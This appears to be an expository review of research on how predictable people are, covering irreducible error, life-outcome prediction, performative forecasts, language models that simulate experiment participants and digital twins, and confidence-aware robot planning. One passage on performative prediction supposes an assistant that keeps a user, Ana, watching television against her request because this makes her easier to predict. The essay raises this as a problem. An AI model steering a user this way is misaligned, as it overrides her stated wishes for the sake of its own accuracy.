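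| Task | Naive error | Theory's error | Irreducible error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing gambles | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| Choosing an action in a new game | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Inventing coin flips | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

A better theory could have removed almost none of prospect theory's remaining error, even though that error looks large. No method could predict the coin flips much better than chance, but the best theory still missed most of the small pattern they contained. Neither result could have been seen from the size of the error alone.

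When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their answers to five of the gambles and predicted their other answers separately for each group, the lowest achievable error fell to about 55. Part of the previously irreducible error had come from making the same predictions for cautious and adventurous students.

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists several more tasks in which economic theories are nearly complete, such as predicting average rates of cooperation. But a score applies only to the data used to calculate it. All the Zurich gambles had two possible outcomes. When Peterson and colleagues collected choices between thousands of pairs of gambles, neural networks found patterns that prospect theory had missed. A very flexible theory can also score well because it can fit almost anything. *Theory as data compression*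 (2026) describes a check for this, called restrictiveness, which measures how well the theory fits invented data. If it fits invented data well too, we learn little about people from its fit to the real data.

The method also needs many responses to exactly the same question. Ana's evenings never repeat exactly, so nobody can calculate her irreducible error this way.

### Predicting lives six years ahead

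The attempt to predict children's grades was part of the Fragile Families Challenge, whose organisers published the results in 2020. About 160 teams used the survey data to predict six outcomes at age 15, including grades, eviction and whether a parent lost a job. Researchers usually score such predictions with

R² = 1 − (model's squared error) / (squared error of always predicting the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best entry for grades scored 0.19. Knowing whether her husband is away would improve predictions of Ana's evenings by the same proportion, since 1 − 0.17/0.21 is also 0.19. For all six outcomes, the winners did only modestly better than a simple model with four variables. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, note that about 73% of the entries in the data were missing, but they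 think it plausible that lives are inherently unpredictable over six years.

Six outcomes might have been an unlucky selection, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 from the same study, again using data up to age 9. The outcomes ranged from household income to how often the teenager ate breakfast. The researchers prepared more than 15,000 variables and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They chose the best model on one part of the data and scored it on another, so that luck in the selection would not inflate its score.

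The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the winning model was no better than predicting the average for everyone.

Cantrell and colleagues also compared each winner with a model that used a single, automatically chosen variable. The winner's median advantage in R² was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the winners had a median R² of 0.35, their median advantage was only 0.06. The one-variable model did better than the winner for 31% of outcomes, because with so few families it was hard to tell which of thousands of models was best.

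A few outcomes were much more predictable, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the teenager's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). For height, a model with just two variables, the child's sex and height percentile at age 9, also reached 0.62. Height had seemed to be one of the rare cases in which the complex models had a large advantage, because the best single variable, sex, reached only 0.33.

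| Kind of outcome | Median R² |
|---|---|
| Height and weight | 0.49 |
| About a parent only | 0.11 |
| Scales that combine several questions | 0.06 |
| All other outcomes, not combined into scales | 0.02 |
| About the teenager only | 0.02 |

Outcomes varied widely within each group, so none of these categories is a reliable guide to what can be predicted. The advantage of scales makes sense because chance influences on the answer to one question tend to cancel out over several.

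These results do not establish that lives are unpredictable in principle. Cantrell and colleagues had 2,121 families and several times as many variables, so much of the error could be learning error. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) list three other explanations to rule out before concluding that the outcomes themselves are unpredictable: too little data, too narrow a range of methods, and missing or badly measured facts. They conclude that the Fragile Families Challenge tried a good range of methods but could not exclude the other two explanations. The results may also not generalise, because the families were poorer than average and adolescence is a volatile age. Another study predicted hourly wages among Americans in their forties with an R² of 0.53.

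### Why a person's next choice is a different problem

Much less can happen between Ana's request at six and the end of an episode at midnight than in six years, when a parent might die or a child might change schools. Lundberg and colleagues are less pessimistic about short-term predictions, and about cases where a person's past behaviour is a good guide to the same behaviour later. Ana's evenings meet both conditions, since the assistant has seen her make the same choice hundreds of times. A survey at age 9, by contrast, has no record of how a child behaves at 15. A median R² of 0.03 for predictions about teenagers' lives is therefore almost no evidence about how well the assistant can predict whether Ana will press play tonight.

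Tonight may still be hard to predict. If Ana watches on 70% of nights, independently of one another, the assistant can be fairly confident that she will watch on between 16 and 26 of the next 30, but it will often be wrong about any particular night. A streaming service that only needs to know how much traffic to expect can average over millions of viewers, whereas the assistant has to decide what to do for one.

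Better data may help more than better algorithms. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. It describes a competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. Some used official registers with details of the income, work, housing and families of about six million people. Others used a survey that had known outcomes for only 1,382 people but covered their health, values and plans.

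The researchers scored predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted parents who had a child with the share of actual parents the model identified. A perfect score is 1. The best model using the registers scored 0.59, and the best using the survey scored 0.76. These scores are not directly comparable, because more people in the survey sample had children, but the survey model also did better when both made predictions for the same people. A simple model using only whether and when people intended to have a child scored 0.64. The survey models did much worse without the questions about intentions.

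Beyond about 100,000 people, adding more people's register records improved the predictions very little. Two newer methods, a fine-tuned language model and a network trained on sequences of life events, each scored 0.57, slightly below an established method based on decision trees. Among people with both register and survey data, adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68.

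Sivak and colleagues could also estimate part of the irreducible error, because doctors know roughly how chance affects conception and pregnancy. They simulated people who knew whether they wanted a child, never changed their minds and always acted accordingly. Only the timing of conception, the loss of pregnancies and failures of contraception were random. In this simulation, the best possible score for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. Real people also change their minds, lose jobs and separate, so the true limit is probably lower.

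Asking people about their plans can be more useful than a vast archive of their circumstances, which is encouraging for Ana's assistant. But unlike most would-be parents, Ana regularly fails to do what she intends. If she says at six that she will be asleep by midnight, taking her literally would give a poor forecast. Her statement could still be useful evidence if the assistant learned how often she keeps to such plans, and whether she sounds different on the nights when she does.

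Newer methods may also do better than those Cantrell and colleagues used. They mention models pretrained on many different tables of data, which need fewer examples of each new task, but nobody has yet tried these on the 484 outcomes. However, their test was easier than practical use in one respect, because all the children grew up at the same time, whereas a model in practical use has to predict people whose circumstances may have changed since its training.

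### Forecasts that change what people do

A forecast can also fail because people hear it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible because anyone who believed an authoritative forecast would act on it and so alter the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a public forecast can come true if the forecaster allows for its effect (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

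Suppose 80% of drivers take a certain road when there is no forecast, and that predictions of heavy traffic put some of them off. If a traffic service publishes a forecast that a share f of drivers will take the road, the share that does is

0.8 − 0.6f

A forecast of 0.8 would have been right if the service had kept it private, but publishing it changes the share to 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.32. The only published forecast that comes true is 0.5, the solution to f = 0.8 − 0.6f.

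Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a public forecast of the share of people who will do something can stay correct after people react to it, as long as the actual share changes continuously with the forecast. If the forecast is 0, the actual share can't be lower, and if the forecast is 1, it can't be higher. If the actual share never jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the two must be equal for at least one forecast in that range.

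The service still has to find that point. It might publish each day's result as the next day's forecast. Starting from a forecast of 0.8, it would see shares of 0.32, 0.608, 0.435 and 0.539, which would gradually settle at 0.5. This works because each extra 10 percentage points in the forecast keeps away only 6 points of drivers. If it kept away 12, a forecast of 0.6 would lead to 0.38, then 0.644, then 0.327, moving further from 0.5 each time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a similar condition for machine-learning systems that developers repeatedly retrain on new data. Retraining is sure to settle only if people's behaviour is not too sensitive to the system's predictions.

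Simon was interested in elections, where a confident forecast may persuade the favourite's supporters to stay at home. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a simple formula for this effect. Under the formula, if a candidate has a 90% chance of winning and a forecaster announces 90%, the chance falls to about 64%. If the forecaster instead announces about 78%, the chance falls to that same figure and the forecast is correct. The formula is only an illustration, and real voters may respond quite differently.

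A yes-or-no forecast may have no correct answer if the person it describes hears it. The philosopher Michael Scriven imagined a contrarian determined to do the opposite of whatever anyone predicts. If Mia is in that mood and the assistant has to tell her whether she will watch another episode, she can make either answer wrong.

| What the assistant tells her | What she does |
|---|---|
| She will watch | Stops |
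| She will stop | Watches |

Both forecasts are wrong. The traffic service could adjust its forecast gradually until it matched the outcome, but the assistant can only choose "watch" or "stop".

If the assistant keeps its forecast private, Mia has nothing to contradict and may be as predictable as anyone else. Someone who overheard the assistant announce a forecast could predict her perfectly, as long as they didn't tell her their own prediction. Secrecy works only if she cannot work out the forecast herself, and Scriven thought a sufficiently well-informed contrarian could. The example therefore shows that a forecast sometimes cannot be both announced and correct, which is a narrower limit on prediction than random behaviour would impose.

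Giving Mia a probability does not solve the problem by itself, because if she watches whenever the announced chance is below 50% and stops otherwise, no single number is right. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can still be accurate on average by randomising, even when people's reactions change abruptly with the forecast. The assistant could toss a coin each evening and announce either 49% or 51%. Mia would then watch on about half of all evenings, which matches the average forecast. But the forecasts would be useless, because they would be about 50% every night and explain none of the variation in what she does.

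*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think jumps are common enough to make the 1954 result irrelevant in practice. How common they are depends largely on whether the forecast is about a crowd or one person. Each driver either takes a road or doesn't, but if some avoid it at a forecast of 40% and others at 70%, the total changes fairly smoothly. If a radio station broadcasts a warning whenever the forecast passes 60%, many drivers may avoid the road at once, making the total jump. An assistant that makes yes-or-no forecasts about one person cannot rely on smooth changes.

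People can respond to a system's policy even if they never see its forecasts. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour once they expect the policy to continue. This is known as the Lucas critique. Suppose Ana's assistant has occasionally pushed back her first meeting after a late night, and its records show that she slept an hour longer when it did. If it starts doing this every time, she may come to count on the later start and stay up for two more episodes. The assistant could not have predicted this from its records, accurate as they were, because they all came from evenings when she expected to get up early.

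A forecast can also cause the behaviour it predicts. Suppose the assistant queues the next episode whenever it predicts that Ana will watch, and turns the television off whenever it predicts that she will stop. She watches 90% of the time when the episode is queued, but turns the television back on only 20% of the time when the assistant has turned it off. An assistant that always predicted watching would then be right on 90% of nights, and one that always predicted stopping would be right on 80%.

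Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model stable if it looks optimal on the data its own use produces, and they compare this to an echo chamber. Both of Ana's possible assistants would be stable, since neither would collect evidence against its usual prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also say a model can predict well either by learning how people behave or by steering them towards more predictable behaviour. If the developers compared the two assistants by accuracy alone, they would choose the one that keeps Ana up, although she has asked it not to.

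## How accurately current AI systems predict people

A system that can steer people may look better at predicting them than it is. Most tests of AI prediction avoid this problem because the participants never learn what the system predicted. In tests, current systems are good at predicting how groups respond on average, but much worse at predicting how one person differs from another, which is what Ana's assistant most needs to predict.

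### Average effects of experiments

Suppose a streaming service wants to know which of several bedtime reminders works best. It could show each reminder to thousands of viewers and compare their average bedtime with that of viewers who saw none. The difference is the reminder's average treatment effect. A language model might be able to estimate this effect without an experiment.

Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this idea in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026). They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects in total. They described an imaginary American to GPT-4, a model from 2023, showed it a message real participants had read, and asked how that person would answer the survey. They repeated this for many imaginary people and compared the average answers under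 different messages.

The effects GPT-4 predicted correlated strongly with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of effects. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. Memorisation alone can't explain its accuracy, because it did nearly as well on studies still unpublished when its training data ended.

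GPT-4 was less reliable about the size of effects. Bickley, an economist who wrote a commentary on the study, notes that its estimates were about twice the real effects. A correlation doesn't reveal this error. If three reminders bring bedtime forward by 2, 4 and 6 minutes, and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is perfect. The streaming service would choose the right reminder but might wrongly conclude that the extra sleep was worth annoying its viewers. Combining GPT-4's forecasts with people's gave better results than either alone.

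GPT-4's correlations were lower for a second collection of 15 very large experiments, though still comparable to those of pooled experts. *The AI interviewer* describes an attempt to repeat 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The attempt reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, a reminder might help people who watch alone but irritate couples. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, GPT-4 chose the correct outcome for about 78% of 319 published field experiments, but did worse on studies of gender and on studies outside the West.

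The weakness at predicting how factors interact matters for a personal assistant. It might correctly predict that reminders get people to bed earlier on average, but it has to decide whether to remind Ana on a night when her husband is at home.

### Centaur's predictions of the next choice

A model can predict a person's choices more accurately if it sees what they have already done in the same session. Centaur uses this information. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built it from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, using text transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. Each transcript contains the instructions, what one participant saw and every choice that participant made. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. The researchers added new parameters to Llama, equal to 0.15% of its original ones, and trained only these. They scored the model only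 on participants' responses, so the training focused on behaviour rather than the wording of instructions.

The researchers held back 10% of the participants for testing. They also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from those in its training data. In one, a familiar game about spaceships searching planets for treasure became a game about magic carpets. In another, participants had three options where similar experiments in the training data had two. A third used logic questions, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

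They measured error with the same penalty that developers use to train language models, −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. The table shows the average penalties converted back into probabilities, so higher values are better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Theory written for that kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
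| Familiar game, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised theories did in all but one of the experiments it was trained on. The researchers also had it play whole sessions, treating its own earlier choices as the participant's. In one task, some people learn by repeating whatever worked and others by planning ahead. Centaur's simulated players included both types and mixtures of the two, as real groups do, so it had learned more than how an average person behaves.

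### Whether Centaur reads the task

People often repeat their choices during an experiment. If someone has pressed the left button nine times, a model can usually predict the tenth press without any information about what the buttons do. Critics suspected that Centaur relied heavily on such patterns. Two studies in 2025 found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy in some experiments when researchers removed the instructions or left only the past choices. But each study covered only four experiments.

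Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a larger test. They trained fourteen models on Psych-101. The models had between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, compared with Centaur's 70 billion. They then removed information in stages from the transcripts of 27 experiments. The table shows the average share of the advantage over random guessing that remained for the eight most comparable models.

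| What the transcript still contained | Advantage over guessing that remained |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the full instructions | 84% |
| Past choices in their usual layout, with vague words such as "a shape" in place of what participants saw and won | −12% |
| Past choices and a minimal description of the options | −26% |

A negative figure means that the models did worse than guessing. They had evidently been using what participants saw and what happened after each choice. When Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials, it made little difference in a task where people pick the odd one out from unrelated sets of three objects, where order carries no information. It made much more difference when each offer depended on the person's previous answer.

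These results are strong evidence against the idea that past choices explain the models' accuracy in general. But the models had trained on complete transcripts, so the vague wording may have confused them as well as withheld information. A model trained only on past choices might do better than the table suggests.

For the fourteen models, success on familiar experiments was also little guarantee of success on new ones. On new participants in the familiar experiments, the eight comparable models had average penalties between 0.509 and 0.537, and a rebuilt version of Centaur scored 0.524. On eighteen new experiments, the eight models' penalties ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger models did clearly better. All fourteen predicted the familiar experiments better than the best model without the extra training, but only three did so on the new ones. The smaller models had learned a lot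 about particular experiments but much less that applied to people elsewhere.

Oh and Gobet suggest that the narrow range on familiar experiments may mark the noise ceiling, though they acknowledge it could instead be a limit of the training method. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, warn that the usual way of testing such methods can create false confidence. In several studies, models that predicted behaviour from task descriptions had learned accidental patterns. Under new conditions, their predictions could be very wrong or even reverse the true relationship.

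Other critics accept Centaur's predictions but deny that they explain anything. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) points out that a serious theory of memory rules out some results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones, whereas Centaur could learn to predict that result as readily as the real one. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that some other language models, given information about one well-known task but not trained on it, fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model can fit a whole dataset well and still fail on the few comparisons that the experiment was designed to make.

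An assistant can be useful without explaining anyone's mind, but explanation matters when circumstances change. If Ana stays up because of her body clock, a theory of sleep, unlike a pattern in her viewing log, can predict how a flight across six time zones will affect her.

### What post-training does to a model's imitation of people

Most people use language models that have gone through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) examined whether post-training makes models better or worse at imitating people. They built a larger collection of transcripts, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They then compared base models from three open families, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3, with the assistants developers had made from them.

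The base model gave people's actual responses more probability in almost every comparison. The researchers express the difference as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores; psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small. The average d was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. The gap was widest in experiments on reasoning and language. It has also grown from one generation of Qwen to the next:

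| Generation | Average gap between base model and assistant (d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models themselves kept improving. Binz and colleagues found that a post-trained model's most probable answer matches people's answers less often than the base model's does. Overconfidence alone would not explain this, because it would make the model's predictions less varied than people's answers without changing which answer is most probable. Binz and colleagues think a likelier cause is that developers reward correct answers, which overwrites some of the mistakes that base models have learned from human text.

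Giving a model facts about the participant, such as age, nationality, education and psychiatric diagnoses, made almost no difference to its accuracy. The effect ranged from slightly harmful (d = −0.02) to slightly helpful (d = 0.02), even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. The facts may have added little because the transcripts already contained each person's earlier responses in the session.

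Whether post-training makes a model less like people depends on what the training rewards. Centaur, which went through a kind of post-training, predicted responses in new tasks better than its base model did (d = 0.28). In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, which improved the models' predictions in studies that were not in the training data.

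These results apply only indirectly to Ana's assistant, because Binz and colleagues measured how well a model responds as if it were the participant, while the assistant has to answer a question about her. A model that doesn't respond as Ana would might still predict that she will watch a fourth episode. The average gaps are also small, and the study needed both a base model and its assistant version, so it covered open models and not the leading commercial ones. If imitation proves useful for prediction, a developer could keep a separate base model for that purpose and let the assistant query it.

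### Models that expect people to be too rational

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models directly what other people would choose in the 9,831 pairs of gambles that Peterson and colleagues had analysed. The models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two Llama 3 models.

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices between gambles, it overestimated how closely those choices follow average payoffs. Many people, for example, prefer a certain $5 to an even chance of $11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $5.50 on average. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option that pays more on average, while people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that option. The correlation between its predictions and people's choices was 0.61. Larger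 models generally predicted more rational choices than smaller ones. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, GPT-4o gave less rational answers, which were closer to what people had chosen.

Some of the apparent irrationality probably came from guessing, which Thomas and colleagues suspected among these participants. Guessing lowers the correlation between people's choices and any sensible rule. But it doesn't fully explain the models' errors, because networks trained on the same data predicted people's choices well.

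Without step-by-step reasoning, the models made a different mistake. GPT-4 Turbo's answers looked like a mixture of two strategies, one that used the stated probabilities correctly and one that ignored them. So telling an assistant to think less would not make its predictions about people realistic.

Liu and colleagues also gave the models a task like the one Ana's assistant has: inferring which objects a person likes from the set of objects they choose out of several. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers. Human observers also tend to assume that other people choose rationally, even though they often don't do so themselves, so the error is hard to notice. If an assistant concludes that Ana would rather watch than sleep, a tester who sees only her viewing log may well agree.

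Later work has mostly examined the choices that newer models make for themselves. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before answering were more consistently rational than models that don't, and tended to maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that as models became larger and more advanced, their answers to questions about preferences grew more human-like, but their answers to questions about beliefs were often rational.

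Other studies suggest that models sometimes exaggerate human habits. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), models playing rock-paper-scissors changed their move after a loss in a more fixed pattern than people did. In a repeated game where cooperation is worthwhile only if the game is likely to continue, models cooperated more when the instructions mentioned the future, even if the chance of another round was zero. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a forecasting task in which people overreact to news when conditions are stable and underreact when conditions are changing. The models reacted less than people in both cases, so they were more rational than people in stable conditions and less rational in changing ones.

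The right correction to an assistant's predictions therefore depends on the situation, so a designer can't simply make the predicted behaviour uniformly less rational. Finding the correction requires either data on how people behave in that situation or a theory of the errors they make.

### Digital twins of particular people

A digital twin is a language model meant to answer as a particular person would, using detailed information about that person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most thorough tests of the idea. The participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and background, which took almost two and a half hours on average. The researchers gave each person's answers to GPT-4.1, then asked the people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies. These studies measured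 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job.

They measured accuracy as one minus the average error, with error expressed as a share of the scale's range. If Ana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin's accuracy is 0.83. For each question, they also measured the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that did too.

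| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers reach an accuracy of 0.629 because few guesses land at the wrong end of the scale, so the twins' accuracy of 0.748 is an improvement of 0.119. Most of that improvement came from general patterns in how people answer, and 0.014 of it, or about 12%, came from personal information. The difference between the full twins and those given only demographic facts could be due to chance.

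The full twins were better at ranking people than twins given only demographic facts. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar backgrounds who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. The demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while the full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but the full twins' answers correctly show who feels less in control. Still, a correlation of 0.197 means that the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people.

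Some of the errors were systematic. The twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. They also answered factual questions correctly when their human counterparts did not. In one new experiment, people tended to stick with whichever option was already selected, but their twins did not. The twins did show this tendency strongly in a famous older experiment, probably because the model's training data described it. They also reported less use of services such as Netflix and TikTok than the real people did.

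### How another study reached 85%

In an earlier study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and used the transcripts to build similar agents. According to *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, the main result was that the agents reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

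The 85% is compatible with the low correlation that Peng and colleagues found, because the two figures measure different things. The 85% is relative to people's own consistency, which makes it higher than the raw accuracy. An earlier test of the twins that Peng and colleagues used, for example, found a raw accuracy of 72%, which rose to 88% when the researchers divided it by how consistently people repeated their answers.

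Park and colleagues also reported a correlation much higher than 0.197, but they calculated it across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for each question. An invented example, with answers on a scale from 1 to 7, shows how much this difference matters.

| Statement | Ana | Her husband | One generic twin for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| I like music | 6 | 7 | 6 |
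| I go to bed too late | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| I enjoy filling in tax forms | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The generic twin's answers correlate at 0.94 with both Ana's and her husband's, because nearly everyone prefers music to tax forms. But the twin predicts the same answers for both of them, so it contains no information about how they differ. A high correlation across questions can therefore come mostly from general knowledge about people.

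The questions may also have differed in difficulty. The General Social Survey is well known, so many of its results could have been in a model's training data, and a two-hour interview might touch on the same subjects. Peng and colleagues included many new questions. They could not check how much Park and colleagues' interviews overlapped with the survey, because those data are not public. Interviews might also be a better source of information than questionnaires. Finding out how much each explanation contributes would require testing both kinds of twin on the same people and questions.

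### Results on newer models

Many of these results come from older models. The forecasts of average effects used GPT-4, and the direct predictions of other people's gambles used models from 2024. Peng and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a DeepSeek model, but none improved on GPT-4.1, whose best correlation under any settings was 0.232. Twins built on Centaur, which was trained on how people behave in experiments, did worse than those built on GPT, so this training did not help the model to tell these people apart.

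Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested whether digital twins based on several models from 2026 reproduced 16 effects, mostly well-known biases, that researchers had measured in a sample of real people. Twins based on DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, but those based on Gemma 4 reproduced only 5. In one task, the best strategy is to bet on the more likely outcome every time. Every model did this, compared with about 30% of people. Correlations between twins' and people's answers to single questions were mostly below 0.3.

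None of these studies included the leading commercial models of late 2026, which may predict people more accurately. But progress in mathematics or programming is weak evidence that they do, because success in those fields depends on giving correct answers, and a model of Ana also has to predict her mistakes.

Better information about a person may help more than a better model. When Zhang and Ma asked digital twins to predict answers to a personality test, giving them only the most relevant facts about each person worked almost as well as giving them everything the researchers had. Demographic facts alone were much less useful. Larger amounts of loosely relevant text may not help at all. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave older models people's social media posts and asked them to complete a personality questionnaire as those people.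 The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and the models had particular trouble with people whose traits were unusually strong or weak.

Ana's assistant usually has an easier task than these twins, which had to answer questions the researchers had never asked those people. The assistant faces that harder problem when Ana's life changes. If she starts working night shifts, it will learn much less from her old evenings and have to rely more on what people in general do, what little it can infer about her character, and what she tells it.

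## What an AI system can do when people act unexpectedly

If Ana starts working night shifts, her AI assistant will forecast her evenings badly for a while, however good its model of human psychology is. It may still avoid doing harm if it detects that its forecasts are failing and acts more cautiously until they improve. Some prediction errors are unavoidable, so a system needs safe ways to respond to surprises. If those responses worked well enough, better prediction might also matter less.

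### Robots that doubt their own forecasts

Roboticists have developed this idea furthest, because a robot that is confidently wrong about where someone is walking may hit them. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a small drone that has to cross a room while a person walks through it. The drone predicts her path with a noisily rational model, which assumes that she is heading for a known place and will probably take the most direct route. But she walks around some spilt coffee that the model doesn't include. If the drone always treated this model as reliable, it would keep predicting the direct route and might fly dangerously close to her.

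Avoiding a puddle is perfectly rational, so the drone would be wrong to conclude that she moves at random. Fisac and colleagues instead treat β as a measure of how well the model is working at the moment, which they call "model confidence". The drone considers about ten values of β and updates the probability of each one after every movement:

new probability of β ∝ P(movement | β) × old probability of β

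Suppose a walker values going to the door at 1 and turning away at 0, and the drone initially treats β as equally likely to be 0 or 3. She turns away 50% of the time if β is 0 and 4.7% of the time if β is 3. If she turns away once, the probability that β is 0 therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.047), or about 0.91.

| What the walker has done | Probability that β = 0 | Forecast that she will head for the door next |
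|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Turned away once | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Turned away once, then taken four steps towards the door | 0.44 | 0.75 |

After one surprise, the drone needs four ordinary steps to regain its initial confidence in its model. If she kept turning away, the forecast would approach 0.5 but never fall below it. The drone would learn that it couldn't predict her, but it couldn't learn that she wanted to go somewhere else unless its model included other destinations, which Fisac and colleagues also allow for.

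In a real room she could walk in many directions, so a low β spreads the forecast across the floor. The drone accepts only routes with an estimated collision probability of 1% or less, so a wider forecast makes it keep further away from her. Considering low values of β also keeps a system from practically ruling out any action on its list, because every listed action is equally likely at β = 0. The system is still unprepared for an action that isn't on the list.

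To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone flew across the room. They compared a drone that adjusted its confidence with one that was always confident (β = 10) and one that was always cautious (β = 0.05). When people walked straight to a destination in the drone's model, all three performed similarly. When people had to avoid the spill, the adjusting drone stayed further from them than either of the others and also arrived sooner. When people walked to a destination missing from the model, the adjusting drone kept about the same distance as the others but finished several seconds faster.

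The recorded walkers could not react to the drone, and the method assumes that people won't react to it. Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* and demonstrated a real drone flying safely around a pedestrian.

The idea also works when the human model is a neural network. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) used a network to predict how drivers would steer and accelerate, and widened its forecasts whenever a driver did something the network had rated unlikely. In one simulation, a car approached a junction at 21 metres per second while a stationary driver began a U-turn. The network had predicted that this driver would stay put or move off slowly. With the adjustment, the car detected a possible collision 52 metres before the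 stop line and stopped in time. Without it, the car detected the danger only 10 metres before the line, less than half the distance it needed to stop, and crashed.

In their other simulation, a driver ignored a stop sign. The network had predicted that he would wait because the cars around him were waiting. Again, the car stopped in time only with the adjustment. Nakamura and Bansal picked both cases because they expected the network to get them wrong, and they tuned the adjustment by hand for both. The results therefore don't show how often it would help on ordinary roads.

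Uncertainty about where people will go restricts a robot more in a crowd. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method fast enough for a robot to forecast the movements of five people at once in a room of about 10 by 5 metres. At first the robot was too cautious, because the places where people might go covered most of the free floor. It became useful only when Lu and colleagues gave it a slightly better model of how people behave, by having it assume that someone standing still would not suddenly move off at speed.

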